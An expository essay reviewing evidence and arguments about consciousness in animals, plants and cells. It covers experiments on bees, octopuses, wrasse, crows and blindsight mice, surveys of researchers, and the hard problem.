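In one form of trace conditioning, a person hears a tone, and about a second after it a puff of air hits her eye. After enough repetitions, she blinks at the tone. People seem to learn this only if they consciously notice the tone, the puff and their order. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* therefore treats trace conditioning in an animal as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the animal consciously perceives the stimulus.

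An animal's similarity to humans is not enough to show that it is conscious, because some similarities are irrelevant. A report on animal consciousness by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses an example from the philosopher Gary Varner. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded, and people eat both, but nobody concludes that cattle hatch from eggs as turkeys do, because biologists know how birds and mammals reproduce. There is no comparable agreed theory about which similarities matter for consciousness.

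The strength of a marker also depends on how often it would appear without consciousness. Suppose a researcher thinks a bee has a 50% chance of being conscious, and then sees it do something that 90% of conscious animals would do. If 60% of unconscious animals would do it too, her confidence should rise only to 60%. If only 10% would, it should rise to 90%. Nobody knows the true figure, because no group of animals is known to be unconscious. The closest substitute is what people do without awareness, since they can report afterwards that they noticed nothing.

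### Bees, octopuses and cleaner fish

In 2022 Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to a feeding area, with small wooden balls lying to either side. The bees kept leaving the path to roll the balls, one of them 117 times, although they got no food for it. Another 42 bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and a chamber of another colour did not. When both chambers were later empty, the bees preferred the colour they had learned to associate with the balls.

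Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, argue that the bees were not just searching for food, since bees give up on an empty flower after a few visits, whereas these bees rolled the balls more as time went on. Young bees also rolled more than old ones, just as young vertebrates play more than adults. The choice of chamber is the most telling result, because it shows that the bees valued the place where they had rolled balls. But evolution could have given bees a drive to handle small objects, perhaps as practice for handling flowers, and such a drive might work without pleasure.

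Bees also seem to have something like moods. In another experiment, they learned that a blue target meant sugar water and a green one meant none, and they hesitated when the target was turquoise. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar water flew to the turquoise target faster. Chittka and colleagues attribute this to an optimism-like state, which depends on dopamine, a chemical that also helps regulate mood and motivation in people.

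In 2021, Robyn Crook tested octopuses for signs of pain. She let each octopus choose between chambers, injected one of its arms with either dilute acetic acid or harmless salt water, and then kept it in the chamber it had preferred. The octopuses injected with acid later avoided that chamber, while those given salt water did not. The injured animals also scraped at the injection site with their beaks. When Crook numbed the injured arm in a chamber an octopus had not liked, the octopus came to prefer that chamber. Uninjured octopuses given the same drug showed no such preference, so the drug was not attractive in itself.

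The groups were small, but the design rules out a reflex, which would pull the arm away from the acid without changing where the animal later chose to go. Critics can still explain learned avoidance without appealing to feeling. *Designing Brains for Pain* discusses an older experiment in which octopuses learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball, and cites work showing that a simple one-way circuit could produce this learning. Such a circuit would need additions to explain why an injured octopus seeks relief and an uninjured one does not, but nobody has shown that these additions must include feeling.

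The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues put coloured marks on the throats of some wrasse, where the fish could see them only in a mirror. After looking in the mirror, the fish scraped their throats as if to remove a parasite. They scraped much less if the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. In a follow-up published in 2022, all 14 new fish scraped at a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. Seeing another fish with the same mark did not make them scrape.

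*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* suggests that passing the mirror test requires awareness of one's own body as a lasting object, though it calls the wrasse results controversial. The fish do seem to connect the reflection with their own bodies. This is weaker evidence of feeling than the octopus results, because a machine could match an image to a body. Coefficient Giving's report mentions a claim that a robot had recognised itself in a mirror.

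### What people do without awareness

The main objection to markers of consciousness is that people can do a great deal without being aware of it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who stopped mid-sentence during an epileptic seizure. The man drank from a cup of coffee, touched a vase, stood up and walked towards the door, all without responding to his name. Then he came round, looking perplexed. In its report, Coefficient Giving asks whether fish might always act without awareness in this way.

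Blindsight, the best-studied example, follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the cortex at the back of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, published in 2026, notes that people with blindsight can distinguish shapes, colours and directions of movement that they say they can't see.

After Larry Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey called Helen, she appeared to be completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey, who tells the story in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), used treats to encourage her to reach for things she might still be able to see. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. Anyone watching would have assumed she could see normally, yet people with similar damage say they see nothing.

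People can also learn without awareness. Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* discusses experiments in which people learned to fear images shown too briefly for them to notice.

Many animals, including insects, stop trying to escape after repeated unavoidable shocks, even when escape becomes possible. Researchers have produced this apparent despair even in rats with severed spinal cords and in cockroaches without heads. Chittka and colleagues report this although it complicates their own case, and add that antidepressants relieve the state in some intact insects but would be unlikely to do so in a headless one. The drug response may therefore be better evidence of feeling than the apparent despair is, though a drug could change an insect's behaviour without changing how it feels.

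One reply is that people may be conscious of more than they report. Somebody who says she saw nothing may have had a faint glimpse that she did not think worth mentioning. *New methods, old questions*, a 2025 review, compares research on unconscious perception to the labour of Sisyphus, because new problems with the methods keep undoing the apparent progress. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. If he is right, blindsight is not an example of sophisticated behaviour without experience, though his argument does not explain the headless cockroaches.

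In humans, conscious and unconscious perception usually have different effects. People with blindsight, for example, rarely act on what is in their blind area unless they are asked to guess. Researchers can therefore test whether an animal has two ways of seeing that differ as they do in humans, rather than whether it can do something clever.

### Seen and unseen cues

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) describe a test of this kind in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*. They first had 36 people look for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When people could see the star clearly, they soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When the star appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image covered it, they said they had not seen it, but they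 chose the wrong chest more often than if they had guessed.

Four rhesus macaques showed the same pattern. They learned to use the clearly visible star, but with the brief one they were right only 43.5% of the time over hundreds of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. If the brief star had just been a weaker version of the long one, the monkeys should have scored slightly above 50%. The team found a similar reversal in a second task.

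Robert Hampton (2021), in *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, praises the experiment but doubts the conclusion. He notes that people can learn the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously, and asks why looking away from a star should require consciousness. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, suggests that a longer cue may be strong enough to enter working memory and override a reflex, whether or not the monkey feels anything. He also calls the argument circular, because the test relies on human reports and so assumes what it was meant to establish, that an animal that behaves like a human also has similar experiences.

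Hampton's question is a good one that nobody has fully answered, but the charge of circularity seems too strong. The argument assumes that the same unusual pattern has the same cause in two closely related species. This assumption could be false, but it is different from the conclusion. It is reasonable for a macaque and would be much riskier for a bee.

In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded neurons in the upper forebrain of two carrion crows trained to report whether they had seen a faint shape. The shape was sometimes so dim that the birds missed it. A coloured signal after a delay showed each crow how to give its answer, so it could not prepare a particular movement beforehand. The neurons at first responded mainly to how bright the shape was. Their later activity predicted what the crow would report, even when the shape was equally bright.

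Nieder's team concluded that they had found a neural correlate of consciousness in crows. Gutfreund objects that they may have found only the correlate of a decision. Every animal that responds to unclear signals has to decide whether something is there, and its brain must represent that decision somehow. He seems right that the experiment can't distinguish consciousness from decision-making. It does show that an animal without a layered cortex can retain a judgement about what it saw, separately from any movement.

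### Mice that act blind

The strongest recent experiment tried to produce blindsight in mice. Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, trained mice to run on a floating ball through a virtual world towards black-and-white targets. If a target appeared on one side as well as in the centre, the mouse got water for running to the side. If only the central target appeared, it got water for running to the centre, which was therefore a way of reporting that there was nothing at the side. The mice learned to do this with more than 95% accuracy.

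The team then removed the left primary visual cortex, which processes the right half of the scene. When targets appeared on the right and in the centre, 14 of 16 mice mostly failed to choose the right-hand target, and the group usually ran to the centre as though the right side were empty. When the researchers showed the right-hand target alone, eight of these 14 mice ran to the right significantly more accurately. They ran right less often when the screen was blank, so they were not doing so at random. About 60% of people who lose conscious sight through this kind of damage have blindsight, which is close to the 57% among the mice.

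The team also tested whether the operation had only made the right target look fainter, so that the mice ignored it when they had a brighter one. Before surgery, they dimmed the right target until the healthy mice also ran to the centre. These mice could not tell the dim target from a blank screen when it appeared alone, but after surgery they could detect a full-strength target alone. This suggests that faintness does not explain why they ignored the right target. In a separate task, four of six mice that acted blind located targets on their blind side significantly more accurately than they had reported them.

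This is better evidence than a test of skill, because the same animal seems to lose one kind of vision and keep another. The main weakness is that the researchers used one display to test whether a mouse reported the target and another to test whether the mouse could use the target. Bhatla and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of prominence under conditions they didn't test could still explain the results, and they call the lost vision only "putatively" conscious.

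They also found that temporarily silencing the hippocampus, known mainly for its role in memory, produced the same blindsight-like behaviour. This is surprising because people with lasting damage to the hippocampus don't report losing their sight. Permanent damage to the hippocampus alone didn't affect the mice's vision either, and the team suggests that the brain finds another route within days. If other laboratories confirm the result, theories of consciousness will have to explain it, since neither global workspace theory nor integrated information theory gives the hippocampus a central role.

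### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka rely on a package of learning abilities instead of a single test. They call it unlimited associative learning, and Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features:

- Compound stimuli: the animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell.
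- Novel stimuli: it can learn about things that neither instinct nor past experience has given it a reason to respond to.
- Second-order conditioning: after learning that a light predicts food, it can learn that a tone predicts the light, and so build up long chains.
- Trace conditioning: it can connect two events with a gap between them.
- Flexible values: it can quickly change how it treats something, for example when a predator moves in near a good source of food.

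The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form all the possible associations. Twenty features that can each be present or absent already make more than a million combinations.

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of things that living systems do, such as growing, reproducing and keeping a boundary. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one property that could arise only in systems that did everything on the list, and chose the ability to pass on endlessly varied traits. A system with that ability has therefore completed the transition to life.

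Ginsburg and Jablonka list eight abilities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness. An animal must combine features into objects, attend selectively, represent the world and its own body, and hold information together over time. It must also evaluate things, act, distinguish itself from its surroundings and share information widely across its brain. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. For example, an animal can't learn about a buzzing black-and-yellow object without combining its features, and it can't learn what its own actions do unless it can tell their effects from other changes. They therefore conclude that an animal that learns in this way belongs to a lineage that has completed the transition to consciousness. The absence of such learning is inconclusive, because a simpler animal might be conscious without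 it.

They think most vertebrates learn in this way, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They think sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms probably don't. If so, consciousness may have evolved three times, and in vertebrates no later than the Cambrian.

This distribution is an educated guess. Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. In bees and flies, the evidence for compound learning comes from vision and the evidence for second-order conditioning from smell, so two separate, more limited systems might be responsible. Smells also linger, so it is hard to be sure that the trace conditioning experiments had a real gap between the smell and the outcome.

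The argument is weakest where it infers feeling from the eight abilities. Researchers may agree on the list because it describes human minds well, but their agreement doesn't show that anything with all eight abilities has experiences. *Designing Brains for Pain* similarly objects that nobody has shown that learning about compounds requires feeling. Experiments could test whether people can learn in all five ways about things they have not consciously noticed. If they can, the marker would be much weaker evidence of feeling. Learning to fear an unnoticed image would not be enough, because it is a much simpler kind of learning.

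Human babies are another difficulty, because they seem to feel hunger long before they can learn in all these ways. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, answer that the marker concerns evolution, not individual development. In their view, babies are conscious because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved for this learning. This is sensible, but it makes the learning a clue to what kind of brain an animal has, so feeling would depend on how that brain works.

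### Small brains that pass and large brains that fail

If consciousness increased with neural complexity and these tests measured consciousness, animals with more complex brains should do better on them. Some evidence for this comes from animals with the simplest nervous systems. Roundworms such as *C. elegans* probably lack unlimited associative learning, while all the animals thought to have it possess brain regions for combining the senses, storing memories and assigning value. This fits the idea that consciousness needs a minimum level of neural organisation, although researchers have studied learning in few species of worms and molluscs.

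Above that minimum, the pattern largely disappears. Fruit flies show several of the same kinds of learning as rats, with about a thousandth as many neurons. Rats will enter a colder chamber to get a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh pleasure against discomfort, and researchers have reported similar trade-offs in iguanas and hermit crabs. Bumblebees can learn to pull a string to drag an artificial flower out from under a transparent cover. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* attributes the spread of this skill to ordinary associative learning, even though it looks like insight. Animals may therefore need only a simple rule to pass a test that looks demanding to people.

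The ranking from mirror tests is even stranger. Chimpanzees, dolphins, magpies and a fish, the cleaner wrasse, have reportedly passed. When Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested three Asian elephants in 2006, only one passed. Rhesus macaques usually fail, but in 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues got most of their monkeys to pass by first training them to connect what they saw in the mirror with a laser that irritated their skin. Few people would conclude from these results that the training made the monkeys more conscious, or that a wrasse is more conscious than a macaque.

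An animal may fail the mirror test because the test doesn't suit its species. In the 2022 study, wrasse ignored blue and green marks and scraped only at brown ones, which look like parasites. A researcher who had tried only blue would have concluded that wrasse can't recognise themselves. Elephants often cover themselves in mud and may not care about one more mark. Dogs pay little attention to their reflections, but Alexandra Horowitz found in 2017 that they sniffed their own urine for longer when she had added another scent to it. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues warn that researchers who look only for human-like signs of consciousness are likely to miss it in other species.

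### How likely and how much

Nearly all of the tests measure learning, perception or choice, which can differ between two animals that feel equally strongly. So even if species with more complex brains had done better, that might have shown only that they are cleverer.

Evidence that an animal is conscious is also different from evidence of how conscious it is. Chittka and colleagues conclude that several lines of research together make it increasingly probable that insects have some form of experience. Someone who read all this work might become 95% confident that macaques are conscious and 40% confident that bees are, but it would not follow that a bee is less than half as conscious as a macaque. Similarly, a doctor may be more confident that one patient has a fever than that another does, but the second patient could still turn out to have the higher temperature.

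Researchers could come closer to measuring degrees of consciousness by comparing how finely rats, iguanas and crabs weigh cold against sweetness. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* says nobody has yet made this comparison across species. The results would be evidence about evaluative richness, one of the paper's five dimensions. But an animal that noticed only large differences might still feel each of them intensely.

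The best experiments on conscious perception are even less suited to measuring degrees, because the animal has to give one of a few fixed answers. The crow reports that the shape was there or that it wasn't, and the mouse runs to one target or another. Even if the mouse experienced the target dimly, it couldn't report that. Rats and mice can learn to decline a difficult choice when they are unsure, so they might be able to give more graded answers. Researchers would then have to tell whether an animal was unsure whether it had seen something or sure that it had seen it faintly, a distinction that people can make in words but an animal may not be able to make.

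## Living things without brains, and how sure researchers are

The widest form of the continuum claim covers plants, fungi and single cells as well as animals. Koch bases this view on integrated information theory, since a bacterium's Φ is unlikely to be zero. Most other supporters rely on how organisms without brains behave, but Koch gives this evidence little weight. He writes that trees may communicate, adapt and learn, but that all of this could happen without experience.

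### Conscious cells

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška think that consciousness began with life. Reber, Miller and colleagues argue in *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023) that every living organism is conscious and nothing else is. CBC stands for "cellular basis of consciousness". They point out that bacteria find their way around, retain memories and form colonies in which some cells take risks that benefit others. *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* (2016) gives the further example of the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell with many nuclei. Its growth slowed at each of three regularly timed signals, then slowed again when the fourth was due, although no signal came.

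Reber and colleagues also make two arguments that don't depend on behaviour. The first, which they call the emergentist's dilemma, is that anyone who thinks consciousness arose later must explain how a species that feels could descend from one that felt nothing. The second is that nobody has identified anything neurons do to produce consciousness that other cells can't.

The dilemma has less force against a gradual origin, such as the one Godfrey-Smith describes, in which no unfeeling parent has a fully conscious child. Reber and colleagues admit that it also applies to their own view, because the first cells came from lifeless chemistry. The question about neurons is fair, but it applies equally to the structures that Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) propose instead in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*. For example, nobody has shown why the electrically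 excitable membrane around every cell should feel anything.

The theory also fits poorly with the graded view. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, note that early versions of the theory gave cells only the most basic kind of experience, but recent versions add self-awareness. A self-aware bacterium would rank above many animals on the grades of consciousness that Irwin reports, so consciousness would hardly rise with complexity.

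### How a bacterium finds food

A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and tumbles that point it in a new direction. Its receptors in effect compare the current concentration of a food chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the food. Robinson and colleagues accept that this involves a sort of short-term memory, but a few chemical reactions account for all of it, and a fairly simple set of equations describes those reactions.

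Once chemistry explains a bacterium's behaviour, there is no longer a reason to suspect that it has feelings, but this does not prove that it has none. Some researchers conclude that the chemical explanation leaves no place for consciousness. That goes too far, because a human brain also runs on chemical reactions, and a complete description of them would not show that people feel nothing. People know from their own case that they have feelings, though, whereas the only reason to suspect feeling in a bacterium was its behaviour.

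Other behaviours that seem intelligent have similar explanations. Some bacteria prepare for a change in oxygen when the temperature changes, which looks like learned anticipation. Robinson and colleagues attribute it to natural selection rather than individual learning: the two changes often occurred together, so bacteria with mutations that linked the responses did better. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, discuss amoebas and cancer cells that find their way through mazes. The cells break down the chemical they are following, which soon runs out in dead ends but is replenished along the route to the source. A cell that always moves towards the higher concentration will therefore usually take the correct turn.

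If every cell is conscious, so are the trillions of cells in a human body. Mallatt and colleagues object that brain injuries reduce a person's consciousness, but losing other cells does not. Reber suggests that the body's cells handed over some of their consciousness to the nervous system while each kept its own. That would explain the difference, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

### Plants

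Paco Calvo, a philosopher at the University of Murcia, is a leading advocate of research into plant consciousness. In *Consciousness and cognition in plants*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021) argue that nobody should rule out in advance that plants feel, though they don't claim to have shown it. They point out that plants do many things people once thought only animals could do. Thale cress makes toxins when it detects the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, but not in response to wind or insect song. Dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards the scent of a tomato plant rather than that of wheat. The leaves of one Mediterranean mallow turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without any sun.

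Plants also carry electrical signals, partly through the phloem, the tissue that transports sugar. The physicist J. C. Bose measured these signals a century ago and regarded the phloem as the plant's nerve (Trewavas, 2021, *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems*).

In 2019 Lincoln Taiz and colleagues replied that consciousness requires a brain above a threshold of complexity. They took the threshold from Feinberg and Mallatt's work, and plants, which have no neurons, fall far short of it. This argument persuades anyone who already thinks consciousness needs a brain, but Calvo questions that assumption.

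Mallatt and colleagues compared signals in animals and plants. Nerve impulses in animals travel at 0.5 to 100 metres a second, and the corresponding signals in plants travel at 0.04 to 0.6 metres a second. A burn or wound sets off a different signal in a plant, the closest it has to a pain signal, which moves at about a millimetre a second. At that speed it would take about 17 minutes to cover a metre, but it fades before getting that far. The plant then can't produce another for at least ten minutes.

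Slowness alone doesn't rule out feeling in plants, because their experience might be slow too. Koch expects experience to slow down in animals with sluggish nervous systems. A better objection is that nobody has found feedback in plants' electrical signals. In conscious people, brain regions constantly send signals back to the regions that signal to them, and several theories treat this feedback as necessary for consciousness. But scientists know much less about electrical signalling in plants than in animals, so they could still find such feedback.

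Anaesthetics affect plants too. A Venus flytrap stops closing under ether. Reber and colleagues ask why plants would respond to painkilling drugs if they feel no pain, and why injured plants make anaesthetics of their own. Robinson and colleagues answer that plant cells share many of the molecular parts that these drugs act on in animals, so the drugs would disrupt them whether or not plants feel anything. Plants make substances such as cocaine and morphine as a defence, keep them sealed away from their own living cells, and release them when an animal bites. In Crook's experiment, injured octopuses came to prefer the place where a drug had numbed the wound, but nobody has reported anything comparable in a plant.

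The evidence that plants can learn is also weak. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to use the breeze from a fan to predict where light would appear, but Kasey Markel later failed to replicate the result. Mallatt and colleagues add that even a successful replication would not have shown consciousness. A rat's spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid a shock even when it is cut off from the brain.

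### Recent exchanges about plants

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) renewed their case in *Plant sentience?*, which drew 30 commentaries. One of these, Bennett's *Cognition is not evidence of sentience* (2023), left open whether plants have cognition but argued that no amount of it would be evidence of feeling. Taken literally and applied to animals, this argument would also rule out most of the evidence for feeling in bees and octopuses. In their response, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo warned of double standards. But it is reasonable to treat plant and animal evidence differently when an animal test, such as trace conditioning, has a known connection with human consciousness and growing towards light does not.

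The debate has since moved away from experiments. In 2025 the journal *Protoplasma* published an exchange in which Taiz and the historian Sharon Kingsland accused supporters of plant intelligence of misusing quotations from earlier scientists. Calvo, Trewavas and others wrote rebuttals. In *Understanding otherness*, an editorial in the same issue, Nick (2025) complains that neither side had offered new experiments designed to test its position, and that the discussion seems stuck.

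### Minimal cognition

Part of the disagreement is about words. Every known cell has some minimal cognition, meaning simple sensing, memory and response, and Godfrey-Smith begins his history of experience there. Reber and colleagues deliberately treat "cognition", "sentience" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, so for them evidence that a bacterium has a memory is also evidence that it feels something, without further argument.

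Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, sets a higher standard for cognition. An organism must combine several signals in a way that depends on context, select flexibly among possible responses, and use information from beyond the present stimulus. It must also adjust as a whole in a way that a simple stimulus-response account can't explain. She thinks plants can have this kind of cognition, but she calls it non-conscious and does not treat her criteria as signs of feeling. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026) even attributes emotions to plants, while allowing that plants may not be aware of them.

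The human immune system can recognise a virus it met decades ago, combine many chemical signals and choose among several kinds of attack, all without the person feeling it do so. A vaccinated woman may notice a sore arm, but she doesn't feel her cells storing the memory. Nothing about storing the memory requires the cells themselves to feel it either, although it is possible that they do, as someone who believes in conscious cells could argue.

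### Violins and flutes

The wide claim conflicts with another part of the graded view, that the degree of consciousness depends on neural complexity. If a fern feels anything, consciousness does not require a brain. Bacteria, ferns and oak trees all lack neurons, so the graded view would have to give them the same degree of consciousness, presumably zero.

Irwin avoids the conflict by restricting his continuum to animals with nervous systems. The alternative is to say that consciousness depends on something more general, such as integrated information, which neurons happen to provide in large amounts. This keeps the continuum but gives up the idea that consciousness is essentially a brain process. Neural complexity would then be only a rough guide for comparing some animals with others.

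The psychologist Gustav Fechner defended the second option in 1848, and *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a paper from 2026, revisits his argument. He argued that animals might need nerves to feel while plants do not, just as a violin needs strings to make music and a flute does not. Fechner was right that the importance of nerves in animals doesn't prove that everything that feels needs them. But we can hear a flute's music, and nobody has found an equally direct way to detect feeling in a plant.

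### What philosophers and scientists believe

Few philosophers accept the wide claim. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,092 professional philosophers answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members. The figures below come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, and the rows don't add up to 100% because some people gave other answers or none.

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
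|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |
| Particles | 2.0% | 89.1% |

Scientists who study animals seem more willing to attribute mental states to them. In a survey of 100 animal behaviour researchers, published by Matthew Zipple and colleagues in 2024, 98% attributed emotions to most or all non-human primates, 78% to most or all birds and 53% to most or all fish. Two thirds thought that at least some insects have emotions. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, partly because some scientists use "emotion" for a bodily state that guides behaviour, whether or not the animal feels it.

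The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which began with 40 signatories in April 2024, sorts animals by the strength of the evidence that they are conscious and does not mention plants. It finds "strong scientific support" for consciousness in non-human mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including, at minimum, cephalopods, insects, and crabs and their relatives. It also says that ignoring this possibility is irresponsible when making decisions that affect an animal.

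Andrews, Birch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that a realistic possibility of consciousness is a chance high enough to justify more research and serious concern for an animal's welfare. They compare the evidence to symptoms, which make a disease more likely without proving that a patient has it. In a post, *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews adds that further study might show that some of these species are not conscious.

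Later in 2024 the declaration had 480 signatories, but a critic in The Transmitter called it a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research. That criticism seems too strong for the lower tier, which includes insects, because someone who thinks insects are probably not conscious could still sign. The signatories may therefore disagree widely about how likely insect consciousness is, which limits what we can conclude from their number.

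### Thirty per cent of a fly

Neither the survey nor the declaration measures how conscious any animal is. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that flies are conscious, and that if they are, they are as conscious as people. Ben is certain that flies are conscious but thinks they are only 30% as conscious as people (leaving aside what that would mean). On average, both expect flies to be 30% as conscious as people. But if a discovery proved that flies are conscious, Ann would raise her estimate to 100%, and Ben would not change his.

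The two are easy to confuse because their averages are the same. Multiplying Ann's 30% by Ben's 30% gives 0.09, which is correct only for someone who holds both views. Someone who had only expressed one doubt in two ways would be counting it twice.

The survey figures show how many philosophers consider each kind of thing conscious. They fall steadily from cats to particles, but this doesn't show that consciousness comes in degrees. The figures would also fall gradually if every respondent believed consciousness is all or nothing and each drew the line in a different place, such as below cats, below fish or below flies.

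An individual researcher's confidence can fall in the same way, because researchers have less evidence as animals become less like humans. Confidence also depends on how much research exists. Rethink Priorities notes that scientists have studied some invertebrates, such as fruit flies, in much more detail than others, so low confidence about an obscure worm may only mean that few researchers have studied it.

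If animals with simpler nervous systems were less conscious, they would probably show fainter signs of consciousness, and researchers' confidence would fall. But confidence would also fall if all these animals were equally conscious and consciousness was just harder to detect in the simpler ones. The curve therefore can't show which is true. In the survey, confidence was slightly lower for newborn babies than for cats, but few people would conclude that babies are less conscious than cats.

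## The objection that the hard problem is left untouched

Some critics of the graded view accept all its facts about brains but object that a scale running from simple nervous systems to complex ones doesn't explain why any living thing feels anything at all. Even if researchers agreed on a complete list of which living things feel something and how much, down to every plant, fly and worm, someone could still ask why the ones that feel do so.

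### Easy problems and the hard one

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known statement of the problem in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He calls some questions about consciousness "easy", meaning only that scientists know what an answer would look like, though he expects the details to take a century or two. These questions include how a brain tells stimuli apart, combines information, directs attention and reports on its own states. Each is about a function, or a job that a system does, and a researcher answers it by finding the mechanism that does the job.

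The hard problem is to explain why brain processes such as telling colors apart come with experience. When a woman looks at a ripe tomato, her eyes and brain distinguish wavelengths of light, and she also experiences the color red. A full account of that processing would explain how she finds the tomato among the leaves and why she says "red", but not why she has any experience at all.

Chalmers illustrates the difference with genes. Someone who says "You have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but not how it is a gene" has misunderstood the word, because a gene is whatever does that job. But a person can accept that scientists have explained how the brain distinguishes and reports colours, and still ask why anyone experiences them, without seeming to misunderstand anything.

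Chalmers raised the same question about the leading theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that consciousness depends on neurons in the cortex firing in rhythm, between 35 and 75 times a second. This rhythm might help the brain combine an object's colour with its shape. Chalmers replied that even if this was right, they had not explained why combining the two should feel like anything. He also asked why making information widely available in the brain, the central idea of global workspace theory, should give rise to experience.

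### Pain and heat

Twelve years earlier, in *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) had compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Philosophers use C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever physical process underlies pain.

Levine thought the statement that heat is the motion of molecules left nothing important out. People knew heat as whatever makes the mercury in a thermometer expand and makes things feel warm, and physics explains how moving molecules do this. The statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres may explain how a pinprick leads someone to pull her finger away, but not why the pinprick hurts. As far as anyone can see, the firing of C-fibres could just as well have come with a tickle, or with no feeling. Levine called this an explanatory gap.

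Levine thought the comparison showed only a limit on what we can explain, not that materialism is false. The philosopher Saul Kripke had used a similar comparison to argue that pain can't be identical to a physical process. Levine also considered whether the link between C-fibres and pain might be a basic fact, like the strength of gravity, which physicists measure but don't derive from anything deeper. He found this unlikely, because we expect such facts in fundamental physics and not in something as large and highly organised as a brain.

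### Zombies

The most famous argument about this gap involves zombies. If a woman's physically identical zombie copy burned its hand, it would shout "Ouch!" and look for some ice, but feel nothing. The argument has three steps:

1. We can conceive of such a creature without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of it in this way, it is possible, even if none exists.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts about a person don't guarantee that she has experiences, so experience must be something more.

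Step 2 is the most disputed. Someone in 1700 could have conceived of water without hydrogen, yet such water is impossible, because water is H₂O. Defenders of the argument answer that this person was really imagining a different liquid that looked and tasted like water. They say the same can't be true of pain, since anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but still deny that they are possible.

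The objection to the graded view depends only on step 1. If a complete physical description of the woman is compatible with her feeling nothing, then that description doesn't explain why she feels something, whether or not zombies are possible.

### Why a scale doesn't close the gap

Applied to the graded view, the objection runs:

1. The evidence links neural complexity to what people report, what animals do and how brains respond.
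2. Each increase in complexity can be described without mentioning experience. One animal has more neurons than another, for example, or an extra relay between its eyes and its muscles.
3. Nothing in such a description implies that the animal feels anything.
4. So a scale from less complexity to more doesn't explain why there is any feeling at its lowest conscious level, or why there should be more feeling higher up.

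Step 1 is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that the evidence has nothing to do with experience. When volunteers woke from ketamine and described their dreams, researchers learned that experience goes with complex brain activity, though they didn't learn why.

The objection depends mostly on step 3. Chalmers considered several candidates for the missing ingredient, including chaotic activity and quantum effects, and found the same fault in each, that "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics". By the same reasoning, an account that starts from simple circuits and adds connections gives us only more complicated circuits.

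Gradual evolution doesn't solve the hard problem either. It explains eyes well, because each small improvement helped an animal see a little better, and a modern eye does the same kind of job as a simple light-sensitive patch. But if feeling is more than a job the brain does, then a long series of small improvements in what brains do doesn't explain why any of them involved feeling.

### Explaining consciousness and finding it

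The graded view can be a claim about why consciousness exists, or about which creatures have it and how much. The hard problem is mainly an objection to the first claim. Researchers could discover that consciousness increases with neural complexity without being able to explain why, just as people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how it worked.

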